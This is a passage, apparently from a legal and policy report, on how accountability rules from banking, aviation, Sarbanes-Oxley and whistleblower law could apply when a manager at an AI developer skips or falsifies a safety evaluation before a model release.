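The regulators have penalized few senior managers for failures of supervision. The most relevant case concerns TSB, a bank that moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system in April 2018. The system failed, and many customers could not reach their money. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks' financial soundness, fined the chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not adequately checking a supplier's assurance that it was ready. He had not ordered anyone to skip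 a test or known that the supplier was unready, so Delaware's bad-faith standard would probably have protected an officer in his position.

The better-known cases concern an executive's own conduct. Regulators fined Jes Staley, chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous complaint when he should have left the matter to others. In 2023 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) banned him from senior roles over a misleading letter about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein, and a tribunal upheld the ban in 2025. The 2013 act also made it a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison, for a senior manager to make a reckless decision that causes a bank to fail. Prosecutors do not appear to have charged anyone with it.

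The regime is meant to make executives take care beforehand, so the small number of fines does not prove that it has had little effect. About 95 percent of firms surveyed for a 2020 PRA evaluation said it had improved individual behavior. But the firms were answering their own regulator, and the survey could not separate the regime's effect from other changes since the crisis.

The government now considers the regime too expensive. It and the regulators want to halve the burden while keeping individuals accountable, according to HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026). Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA and PRA finalise rules on SMCR Phase 1 reforms* (2026) reports that most of the first changes took effect on April 24, 2026, with others following in July and September. Larger changes depend on legislation. In 2025 the Treasury proposed taking the certification requirement, the part of the regime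 that covers middle managers, out of statute so that regulators could design something lighter.

Waiting for approval is another drawback. The government wants regulators to decide applications within two months instead of three, and the FCA (2026) says it already does so in 94.7 percent of cases. A bank can tolerate a two-month wait, but an AI company may release several models in that time.

Proposals to apply the idea to AI have mostly concerned banks that use the technology. British regulators asked in 2022 whether each bank should have a senior manager responsible for AI, and most respondents thought the existing roles were enough. A private member's bill from Lord Holmes in the House of Lords would require every business that develops or uses AI to have a designated AI officer. The bill has not become law, and it does not include the approvals, responsibility maps or personal penalties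 that give the banking regime its force.

### Authority over money in aviation

An airline in the European Union must appoint an accountable manager with authority to ensure that the company can finance all its activities and carry them out according to the rules. In the United States, a similar official, called the accountable executive, must control the money and staff needed for safe operations. The executive can delegate work but keeps ultimate responsibility for safety performance. This is meant to prevent a company from holding a safety manager responsible for problems that only someone with a larger budget can fix.

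American rules also require airlines to identify which levels of management can accept a safety risk. A similar rule for AI developers would largely settle whether a waiver was an override. If a developer's filed documents let only the head of safety accept the risk of a missed evaluation, the release manager could not plausibly claim that authority, and the vice president's silence in variant B would not count as consent.

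This arrangement requires staff, audits and a great deal of documentation, and it does not ensure that bad news reaches the accountable executive. Boeing had voluntarily adopted a safety management system before a door plug blew off one of its planes in January 2024. The following month, an expert panel ordered by Congress reported a disconnect between senior managers and other employees on safety culture. Accountable executives also face no automatic personal penalty, since regulators usually act against the company's certificate.

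California came close to requiring a similar role. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have made developers of the largest models designate senior personnel to ensure that employees followed the company's safety protocol. SB 53, the narrower law the state passed a year later, has no such requirement. The EU's Code of Practice only has companies assign responsibility internally.

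### The signatures behind a financial report

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must now certify each quarterly and annual report. They state that, to their knowledge, the report contains no material falsehood, that they are responsible for the company's internal controls, and that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about any fraud by people with a significant role in those controls. An executive who willfully certifies a report knowing it does not meet the requirements faces up to 20 years in prison.

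Top executives cannot check every entry themselves, so many companies ask division heads and controllers to sign certificates for their own areas first. The act does not require these internal certificates, but executives want them as a basis for their own signatures. As a result, a duty the act places on two people produces a chain of certificates that can reach well into middle management.

A similar chain for safety tests would help most in variant B. The vice president, who knew about the waiver and stayed silent, would have to sign a statement that staff had completed both evaluations, refuse to sign, or disclose the exception. In variant C, the release manager could decline to sign because the deadline had left no time for the test, and the chief executive would then have trouble claiming ignorance. The chain would help less in variant A, where the manager was already willing to lie,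 but it would give the manager's superiors a reason to ask for proof.

SB 1047 would also have required developers to submit an annual statement of compliance signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. An early draft required the officer to sign under penalty of perjury, but legislators removed that provision before they passed the bill.

Certification did not make top executives easy to convict. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under the act. He blamed subordinates for a $2.7 billion accounting fraud, and a jury acquitted him in 2005 even though several of them testified against him. The act's wider rules on assessing internal controls cost companies an average of about $4.4 million in the first year, according to a survey of 217 companies by Financial Executives International, a professional association.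 That is a small sum for a frontier developer, but delays could be a greater burden if every release had to wait for a dozen signatures.

### Scapegoats and defensive paperwork

Critics of named responsibility worry that companies will choose in advance whom to blame. TSB's case can support this view, because Abarca was the only person the regulators fined over the failed migration, although the decision to go ahead was not his alone. A developer could likewise name a head of safety who can object to a launch but not stop it, then present that person to regulators when something goes wrong.

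Aviation has the best answer to this because it requires the named person to control money and staff. Similarly, an AI developer's head of safety should hold the responsibility only if they have a budget that the product team cannot cut and the power to delay a launch.

Companies also find scapegoats without such rules. WorldCom had no Sarbanes-Oxley certifications when its finance chief pressed mid-level accountants to make false entries, and one of them, Betty Vinson, still went to prison for five months. xAI blamed an employee it never named. A list of responsibilities drawn up before an incident makes it harder for a company to invent one afterward, but only if regulators or auditors hold a copy. Under that condition, the list should protect middle managers more often than it harms them.

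The complaint about paperwork is harder to answer, because a manager judged on "reasonable steps" has good reason to record each one and to ask subordinates for written assurances, and they then ask the same of their own subordinates. The British government wants to halve the burden, which suggests that much of this work has little value, though it does not show which part.

People can also sign for checks they never made. Clement's checking book at Tesco recorded the special offers as in order every day, but he wrote several of that week's entries after the inspector had come about the complaint. An AI developer could make this harder by having the testing system attach its log to each certificate, so that a release manager could not sign for an evaluation that had never run.

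## How does news of an override reach the board, a regulator or a court?

The business that lost $40 million can recover from the developer without proving that anyone above the release manager knew of the waiver, but claims against people higher up usually fail without that proof. Directors and officers are liable for poor oversight only if they knowingly ignored a red flag or knowingly failed to set up a way to receive one. In California, punitive damages depend on what an officer, director or managing agent knew or did. Even a vice president accused only of carelessness can answer that nobody mentioned the waiver until after the launch. Lawyers in these cases therefore argue about who received which message and whether the model was already in use when they received it.

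### Reporting inside the company

An engineer who notices that an evaluation never ran would normally tell the manager in charge of the release. In variant A, that manager falsified the record, so the engineer needs another way to report it.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to give certain safety staff a way to report anonymously if they believe in good faith that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk (Labor Code section 1107.1, reproduced by FindLaw). Each month, the developer must tell the person who made the report how its investigation is going. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses.

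The quarterly rule could increase directors' exposure to liability. In the 2026 Boeing case, regulators' letters did not count as red flags, partly because the board had not learned what they were about. Directors who have received an engineer's report under SB 53 could not easily make that argument.

The anonymity is limited. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from a legal research institute, points out that the law does not explicitly bar a company from trying to identify the person who reported. If only four engineers can open the test logs, a report that quotes the logs narrows the search to those four. A company could also let its own lawyers run the channel, although their duty is to the company. Employees need only good faith to use the channel, but they need "reasonable cause" for their belief to be protected from retaliation. An honest engineer with weak evidence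 could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under section 1107.1 if the company then fired them.

### Which employees can safely go to a regulator?

If a developer fires an engineer for reporting an override to California's attorney general, two state laws may protect the engineer. The older one, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers employees in every industry, but only if they had reasonable cause to believe they were reporting a violation of law. SB 53 added protection for reports of catastrophic risk even where nobody has broken the law, but only for "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

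It is unclear who fits that description. According to LawAI, a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, and a narrow one only the team that deals with catastrophic risks. The release manager probably qualifies, but an engineer who maintains the testing software might not. Contractors do not qualify, although AI companies often hire them to attack models to find weaknesses. A California Legislature bill analysis lists their removal among the changes to the bill.

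Under SB 53, covered employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The law does not expressly protect disclosures to the public, and LawAI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress.

The remedies for employees are stronger than the state's fines. An employee who sues need only show that the protected report probably contributed to the dismissal. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can order temporary relief early in the case, must consider whether the dismissal would deter other employees from reporting, and can make the company pay a successful employee's legal fees. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is trivial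 for a company with revenue above $500 million.

### Reports about an internal rule

California law usually doesn't protect an employee who reports only that a manager broke a company rule. The engineer in the invented case may be protected, depending on where the developer wrote the two-evaluation rule and what the manager did with the false record.

If the published safety framework promises both evaluations, the waiver violates SB 53, and section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports it. If the rule appears only in an internal checklist, a covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that skipping the test created a catastrophic risk to be protected under SB 53. If the fault seems likely to cause $40 million of damage, that is far below the law's $1 billion threshold. But if the manager sent the false record to a customer to secure a sale, the engineer could report suspected fraud,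 which is illegal whether the rule is in the framework or only in the checklist.

The engineer would probably still be protected if they reasonably but mistakenly thought the checklist was part of the framework. Protection also depends on location. New York's general whistleblower law covers contractors, and it covers reports of serious danger to public health or safety even if the danger threatens only one person.

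Employers have a fair reason to resist protecting every complaint about an internal rule, since almost any disagreement over procedure could become a retaliation claim. Yet the rules at issue here mostly address dangers that legislators have not yet regulated. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) notes that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this point in a 2024 open letter. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after media coverage. Protecting reports about written safety rules, but not about company procedure in general, would meet much of the employers' objection.

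### Federal protection, existing and proposed

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected fraud, including fraud against shareholders. It therefore covers staff at Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX, but would cover staff at OpenAI or Anthropic only once those companies went public. In August, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) still described OpenAI's public offering as expected.

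The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers whistleblowers more money, but it protects them from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC, as the US Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). If a report leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the whistleblower can receive 10 to 30 percent of what the government collects. Dodd-Frank can apply at private companies too, since they can also defraud investors. Under both acts, the engineer would have to connect the waiver to a suspected fraud, for example by pointing out that the company had assured investors it ran every test.

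The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, proposed in the U.S. Senate, would protect people who report violations of federal law involving AI, security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, or "any failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. A failure to respond would be covered even if it broke no law.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | Main remedies |
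| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California Labor Code § 1102.5 | Any employee | A suspected violation of law | Damages, court orders |
| SB 53 | Covered employees | A violation of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Damages, court orders, legal fees |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Employees of public companies and their subsidiaries, and some employees of contractors | Suspected fraud or a breach of SEC rules | Reinstatement, back pay |
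| Dodd-Frank | People who have reported to the SEC | A suspected breach of securities law | Reinstatement, double back pay |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not in force) | Current and former employees and contractors | A federal violation involving AI, a security lapse, or a failure to respond appropriately to serious danger | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but object to the words "failure to appropriately respond". An employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and the company could point to any response, however cosmetic. They also note that the bill leaves out violations of state law, so it would not protect someone merely for reporting a breach of SB 53. Unlike section 1102.5, it also doesn't protect an employee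 who refuses an illegal order. Narrow wording has already hurt whistleblowers under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary, and Congress had to amend the act in 2010.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill with bipartisan support on May 15, 2025, and the Senate sent it to a committee the same day. Legisletter's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, listed no further action as of June 2026, and Congress does not appear to have passed the bill since. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and supporters would then have to reintroduce it.

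### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In the fall of 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on October 1. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and that Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

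OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not publish specifics.

The three researchers gave more detailed accounts. Korbak said the company told him orally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, and replied that "talking to METR was my job". Wang said OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She had received that access for recruiting work, and said she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter on October 8, they denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's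 Astra model to the press and warned that the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that they addressed the letter to bodies including the board's Safety and Security Committee.

On October 29, twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI asking what three people it had dismissed had shared and why that justified dismissal (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). OpenAI reportedly dismissed them after inspecting their personal phones and seeing that their Signal conversations with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, used disappearing messages. The three say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company.

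No lawsuit over the dismissals appears to have become public by early December. If one of the researchers sued under SB 53, a conversation with METR or Redwood would be a weak basis for the claim, because neither is on the statute's list of protected recipients. A warning to a supervisor would be a stronger basis if it concerned a suspected violation or a catastrophic risk. OpenAI would then have to support its account with clear and convincing evidence. A company can fire safety staff for breaking real confidentiality rules, and OpenAI may have evidence that this is what happened, but nobody outside the company can yet judge that.

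### Evaluators inside the company

METR also takes part in a newer arrangement in which outside evaluators work inside AI companies. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

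OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

An evaluator with an employee's access might notice that a release record lists a test that has no results in the testing system. But the evaluator would need permission to see release records, and a team that OpenAI has asked to study a model's reasoning may have no reason to open them. The right to redact the evaluator's report affects the board less than the public, because the board can ask to see the full version. A regulator or a plaintiff could try to subpoena it.

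Outside evaluators also have less legal protection than the developer's engineers. SB 53 protects the developer's employees, and the federal bill would add its contractors. Gitau and colleagues explain that many evaluators are neither, because they work for an organization that partners with the developer. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to protect anyone with access to a nonpublic AI system under a written agreement. Without that protection, an evaluator who reports a false test record to the attorney general relies mainly on the developer's reluctance to end the partnership publicly.

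### Shareholders' right to inspect records

Shareholders suing over poor oversight must plead specific facts before they can demand evidence through the court. To find those facts, they can inspect company records for a proper purpose under Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law. If the purpose is to investigate wrongdoing, they need only some credible evidence that it may have occurred. In the Blue Bell case, the most useful finding was that the board's minutes did not mention listeria.

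Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025. Shareholders can now generally obtain only certain formal records, such as board and committee minutes, materials that directors received, and financial statements. They must describe the records they want with "reasonable particularity". To get anything else, such as emails, they must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are necessary. If a company has no minutes, a court can order it to produce their functional equivalent.

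Companies had complained that shareholders demanded large numbers of emails on thin suspicions, and the new rule gives boards a reason to keep proper minutes. But board records contain only what management told the board. At Teligent, the chief scientific officer's email about being "aligned" on what to tell directors came to light because a bankruptcy administrator controlled the company's files. A shareholder using section 220 today would probably see the board's slides and minutes but not the email that explains them. Texas law, which governs SpaceX, excludes emails and text messages from inspection unless they themselves carry out a corporate action. Private companies often ask employees who receive shares to waive their inspection rights.

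### Privilege and missing messages

Once a lawsuit survives its early stages, each side can demand the other's relevant documents and question its employees under oath. A company can still withhold confidential communications with its lawyers under attorney-client privilege. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that this privilege covers what employees of any rank tell company lawyers so that the company can get legal advice. If the developer's lawyers interview the release manager after the damage occurs, the harmed business normally cannot obtain the lawyers' notes.

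The privilege protects communications but not the underlying facts, so the business can still ask the manager under oath whether the second evaluation ran, and can demand the test logs. Copying a lawyer on an ordinary email about a launch date does not make it privileged. In 2020, a federal court made Capital One hand over a security firm's report on a data breach. The bank had hired the firm through its lawyers, but the court found that it would have commissioned a similar report anyway. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI brought in CrowdStrike partly to advise its lawyers, so a court could face the same dispute in that case.

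Shareholders can sometimes overcome the privilege because they sue on the company's behalf. In 2014, Delaware's Supreme Court ordered Walmart to give investors privileged documents about alleged bribery in Mexico. The company can also waive the privilege, even if an employee objects. Leaders who want to show that a manager deceived them might release the manager's interview and keep the legal advice they received confidential, though a court may then make them release related documents too.

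A company cannot hand over records that it never made or has already deleted. Businesses can generally delete messages on a routine schedule until they have reason to expect a lawsuit, and must then preserve what is relevant. Google let many employee chats disappear after 24 hours even while it faced antitrust claims from Epic Games. In 2023, a federal judge allowed jurors to assume that the missing messages would have hurt Google's case. That penalty depends on the plaintiff discovering the deletion, and does not apply to conversations that were never recorded. SB 53 requires developers to keep for five years whatever they redact from published documents, but has no similar rule for test logs.

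### Tracing the hidden waiver

In variant A, the board's papers repeat the manager's false entry, so a shareholder who obtained them under section 220 would see two completed evaluations and no sign of the waiver. The testing system, however, would have no results for the second evaluation. An engineer or an embedded evaluator with access to that system could notice the gap before launch. After the damage, the business's lawyers could demand the system's logs, unless the developer had already deleted them as a matter of routine.

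Those logs would prove the manager's deception, but they would also help everyone above the manager because they contain no sign that the vice president or the directors knew about it. An engineer's report through the anonymous channel could alert them, but SB 53 requires the developer to share reports with directors only once a quarter. If the engineer reported the false entry a week after the last quarterly update and the model launched a month later, the directors could truthfully say they had not heard about it before the launch.

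## Does the law reward real safety enforcement or only the appearance of it?

If the developer's auditors compared its release records with its test logs, they would catch the manager who hid the waiver, but they would also produce evidence that a regulator or a plaintiff could use against the developer. A company that thinks only of its legal costs may therefore prefer not to check. American law gives companies good reasons to have and document a compliance program, but weaker reasons to make sure it finds violations. Tort damages are the main exception, because the surest way to avoid them is to prevent the harm.

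### When looking costs more than not looking

The law professor Jennifer Arlen first described this problem in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). Under strict corporate liability, a company pays for an employee's violation no matter how hard the company tried to prevent it. Arlen and Kraakman explain in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997) that monitoring then has two opposite effects on the company's expected penalty. It deters some employees, who expect to get caught, but it also makes the authorities more likely to learn of the violations that still happen. If the second effect is larger, monitoring raises the expected penalty.

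Suppose managers at the invented developer override the testing rule in 10 percent of releases, and each override breaks a law that carries a fixed fine. Monitoring reduces that rate to 4 percent, but the authorities now detect most of the overrides.

| | Without monitoring | With monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Releases with an override | 10% | 4% |
| Chance that the authorities detect an override | 20% | 80% |
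| Expected penalty per release, as a share of the full fine | 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.020 | 0.04 × 0.80 = 0.032 |

Monitoring has prevented 60 percent of the overrides, yet the developer's expected penalty has risen by 60 percent. If the fine is $10 million, the expected penalty rises from $200,000 to $320,000 per release. A larger fine makes the problem worse because it widens the gap between the two figures.

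Monitoring can still save the developer money if the law reduces fines for companies that monitor. The reduction has to exceed 37.5 percent, since 0.032 × (1 − 0.375) = 0.020, even before counting the cost of monitoring. With a $10 million fine and monitoring that costs $50,000 per release, it would have to exceed about 53 percent.

The result also depends on how much of what the company learns reaches the authorities. If the authorities detect fewer than half of the remaining overrides, monitoring lowers the expected penalty even without a discount. The cheapest policy for the developer may therefore be to find overrides and deal with them without reporting them. A law that rewards monitoring but not reporting would encourage this.

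Strict liability works better for measures that prevent violations without making them easier to detect. It gives a developer good reason to require two people to approve every waiver, since that rule is mostly preventive. The developer has less reason to audit old release records, because an audit makes violations easier to detect.

Arlen and Kraakman add that employees may not believe a company's threat to report them. A developer wants managers to expect a report if they override a safety directive, but once they have done so, it would save money by staying silent, and the managers know this. The threat becomes more believable if the law punishes the company separately for failing to investigate or report.

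Existing American rules only partly solve the problem. If a release manager commits fraud, federal sentencing credit for an effective compliance program would reduce the developer's fine range by about 43 percent. That is barely above the threshold in the example, and judges almost never grant the credit. Reporting the fraud early earns the developer much more leniency. California's SB 53 does not guarantee a lower penalty for a developer that finds and reports its own breach.

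### What the example leaves out

The example counts only fines, but overrides can also cause harm that the developer has to pay for. Suppose one override in ten causes $40 million of damage and the victims always recover it. Expected damages are then $400,000 per release without monitoring and $160,000 with it, so monitoring saves $240,000. It also raises the expected penalty by 1.2 percent of the full fine, so it saves money overall, before its own cost, if the fine is below $20 million.

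On these numbers, SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is too small to discourage monitoring, which would add only $12,000 to the expected penalty per release. The European Union's fines could be large enough to discourage it. At the $1.2 billion maximum that OpenAI's revenue would imply, monitoring would add $14.4 million per release, unless the European Commission were more lenient with companies that find their own violations.

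Concern for reputation can encourage or discourage safety enforcement. A company that catches a bad waiver before launch may avoid a public disaster, but if it has to disclose the waiver, customers may trust it less than a competitor that never checked for waivers. The example also treats the company as a single decision-maker, but the manager who gains from an early launch rarely pays the fine. Arlen and Kraakman cite evidence that some corporate crimes are more common where pay depends on short-term profits.

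### Compliance for show

If the law reduces penalties for companies with compliance programs, a company may build one just to get the reduction. *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (Krawiec, 2003) argued that this was already happening. A court can easily check that a company has an ethics code, a training course and a complaints line, but it can't easily tell whether they change what employees do. A company that profits from violations can copy these visible features and pay less when it is caught. Honest companies then have to buy the same features, useful or not, because courts may treat their absence as a fault.

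A related worry is that compliance measures may shift blame from the company to individual employees. Laufer (1999), in *Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox of Compliance*, describes the history of corporate criminal law as a series of shifts in risk between companies and their agents. If a company has a written rule against waivers and a signed training certificate for every release manager, it can more easily present an override as one person's disobedience, even if the company's own deadlines made the override likely.

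Krawiec objects to giving legal credit for compliance features that nobody has shown to work, not to compliance programs themselves. She accepts that most corporate managers sincerely want to prevent violations. Prosecutors have partly addressed her objection by asking for evidence that a program works in practice. Coffee (2022) still criticizes "extraordinarily generous" sentencing credits for programs that have failed, and penalties that companies can absorb as a cost of doing business. He also says companies rarely report themselves, despite the legal incentives.

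Arlen would keep a company liable even when its compliance program is good. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*, she opposes giving companies with compliance programs a complete defense but supports agreements that let them avoid conviction. A company that still has to pay something has less to gain from a program that only looks good.

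### Evidence on programs and lawsuits

Krawiec found only three large studies that tested the kind of program the sentencing guidelines recommend, and none of them showed that such programs reduce violations. One covered 485 corporations and the actions that four federal agencies took against them from 1973 through 1980. The most recent found that companies whose programs had more of the recommended features also had more willful and repeat workplace safety violations, and the researchers suspected that some companies used their programs to hide management's involvement. In a separate study, a researcher interviewed 57 employees at four large Canadian companies, and they overwhelmingly said that the ethics code had not changed their behavior.

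These studies are old, and the correlations do not prove that programs fail. A company may expand its program because regulators have already caught it, and a program that works may uncover more violations. Official records also miss many violations. *Evolution of Director Oversight Duties and Liability under Caremark* (Arlen, 2023) cites evidence that some firms commit hundreds a year without the authorities detecting any.

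The evidence that outside inspection works is better. In 2012, Levine, Toffel and Johnson compared 409 California workplaces that the state's safety agency had inspected at random with similar workplaces that it had not inspected. Injury rates fell 9.4 percent at the inspected workplaces relative to the others. Random selection makes this study much stronger than the ones on compliance programs. The effect might be smaller at an AI company, because an inspector can spot an unguarded machine more easily than a skipped model evaluation.

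Oversight liability may change what boards do even though directors seldom lose. According to *Conceptualizing Caremark* (2025), shareholders now bring an oversight suit after virtually every corporate fiasco. Shiman (2025), in *Oversizing Caremark*, examined every Delaware oversight case since the duty began and found that courts rarely hold directors liable. He thinks the duty has nevertheless reshaped boardroom practices. That could mean directors ask better questions, or only that they record more in their minutes.

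Researchers have tried to measure the effect of shareholder suits by studying universal demand laws. These laws require a shareholder to ask the board to sue before bringing a derivative suit, and various states adopted them at different times. If the threat of a suit improves conduct, conduct should get worse after a state adopts such a law. The results conflict:

- Agrawal, Adhikari and Sharma (2025), in *Does Litigation Risk Deter Insider Trading?*, found that insiders' trades in their own companies' shares became more profitable after the laws, especially their sales. This suggests that the threat of a suit had restrained them.
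- Bourveau, Lou and Wang (2018), in *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure*, found that companies disclosed significantly more after the laws, as if the threat of a suit had made them cautious about what they published.
- According to National Law Review's *Does Requiring Shareholder Demand Increase Firm Value?*, a 2020 study by Nguyen, Phan and Lee found that companies borrowed more after the laws and became more valuable as a result.
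- Donelson, Kettell and colleagues (2022), in *The Need to Validate Exogenous Shocks*, found that the laws had no meaningful effect on derivative suits from 1996 to 2015. They also found no evidence of changes in disclosure, accounting, executive pay or governance.

The last finding seriously weakens the other three, because if the laws did not reduce derivative suits, changes in conduct after a state adopted one may have had another cause. Executives might have changed their behavior just because they believed the laws protected them, but that is harder to show. None of these studies is about safety, so they can't show whether the threat of a derivative suit would make an AI company's board more careful about model testing.

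### Wells Fargo's sales targets

For years, executives at Wells Fargo wanted branch staff to sell eight of the bank's products to each household. Many employees could not meet their targets honestly, and some opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The bank had rules against this, as well as ethics training, a complaints line and a team that investigated suspicious sales.

From 2011 to 2016, Wells Fargo dismissed about 5,300 employees for improper sales practices, most of them junior. This looked like strict enforcement, but the bank kept its sales targets, so the people who replaced the dismissed staff faced the same pressure. The bank dropped the targets only after September 2016, when it agreed to pay $185 million to federal regulators and the city of Los Angeles and the scandal became national news. In 2020, it paid another $3 billion to settle federal criminal and civil investigations.

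The bank's directors were also poorly informed. In 2015, management told a board committee that the bank had dismissed 230 people. The directors learned of the other 5,000 or so when the 2016 settlement became public.

Wells Fargo resembles variant C of the invented case, in which the chief executive's deadline leaves no time for the second evaluation. Staff at the bank also had a rule to follow and a sales target that many could meet only by breaking the rule. Firing the employees who broke it gave the bank evidence of discipline without losing any sales.

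Sanctions on more senior people came years later. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, took action against eleven former executives and obtained more than $43 million in penalties from them, according to Banking Dive. It banned the former chief executive, John Stumpf, and the former head of the branch business, Carrie Tolstedt, from banking for life. Tolstedt was the only executive who faced prison. She pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination, and in 2023 a judge sentenced her to six months of home confinement and three years of probation.

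The OCC also pursued three people whose job was to check on others. Claudia Russ Anderson was the branch business's risk officer, David Julian was the bank's chief auditor, and Paul McLinko was an audit director below him. In January 2025, the OCC (2025) announced findings against all three, including that Russ Anderson had failed to "credibly challenge" the bank's incentive pay.

| Person | Penalty in January 2025 | Final penalty |
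| --- | --- | --- |
| Claudia Russ Anderson, risk officer | $10 million | None |
| David Julian, chief auditor, and Paul McLinko, audit director | $8.5 million together | $100,000 and $50,000 |

The two auditors settled in April 2025, according to a second OCC news release (2025). They did not admit the allegations, according to Inman's *$18.5M in fines imposed on former Wells Fargo execs prove elusive* (2025). Russ Anderson settled later that year. She paid no fine but accepted restrictions on working in banking, and she had already lost millions of dollars in pay.

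These reductions do not prove that the three did nothing wrong. Banking Dive describes the last settlement as part of a wider retreat from penalties under the Trump administration. The OCC's case may also have been weaker than it looked. American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0* notes harsh criticism of the administrative judge's rulings. In American Banker's *David Julian, ex-Wells Fargo exec who battled OCC, sounds off*, Julian says the agency added $5 million to his proposed fine because he would not settle, and targeted him to distract from its own poor supervision.

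The bank's board canceled or recovered about $69 million of Stumpf's pay and $67 million of Tolstedt's, together about three times what the OCC collected from all eleven executives. But the board acted only after Congress and the public were paying attention, and by then the bank had been dismissing junior staff for five years.

### What protects directors and executives from paying

Few directors and executives sued by shareholders pay out of their own pockets. Fairfax (2011) goes further in *On the Sufficiency of Corporate Regulation*, saying that corporate law has "essentially removed" their personal liability as a way to influence corporate conduct.

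The first protection is the exculpation clause, a charter provision that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness. Since 2022, Delaware law has also let companies protect senior officers this way, but only against claims that shareholders bring on their own behalf rather than the company's.

A company can also indemnify its directors and officers, which means paying their costs. Deeken (2024), in *Blue Bell Meltdown Serves Up a Double Dip of Danger for Directors*, explains that Delaware permits this in a derivative suit only if the person acted in good faith. Even then, the company can generally pay only the legal expenses, because paying more would refund the money it had just won.

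Insurance fills most of that gap. Delaware lets companies buy coverage for liabilities they could not indemnify themselves. Policies for directors and officers often exclude deliberate wrongdoing, but the exclusion usually applies only after a final judgment. A director who settles avoids the judgment and keeps the coverage, so both sides have a strong reason to settle. Insurers paid for the first Boeing settlement and paid $240 million to Wells Fargo to end a derivative suit over the false accounts.

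Insurance can still fail to cover directors and officers. Blue Bell's directors and officers claimed under the company's general liability policies, which cover accidents that cause injury or property damage. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2023 because a breach of fiduciary duty is not an accident.

In principle, insurers could make companies safer by charging more for poor oversight. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people in the market for directors' and officers' insurance and reported in 2007 that insurers did little to monitor the companies they covered. An insurer might monitor a frontier developer more closely because one claim could be enormous.

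### Shareholders who cannot sue

Before insurance matters, a shareholder has to get a derivative suit into court. *Reviving Shareholder Voice by Redefining Pre-Suit Demand* (2025) describes two mutually exclusive options in Delaware. The shareholder can argue that asking the board to sue would be futile because the directors are biased, as the Boeing plaintiffs did, or can ask the board and challenge its refusal. According to the article, asking first is harder because the shareholder must then show that the board wrongfully refused.

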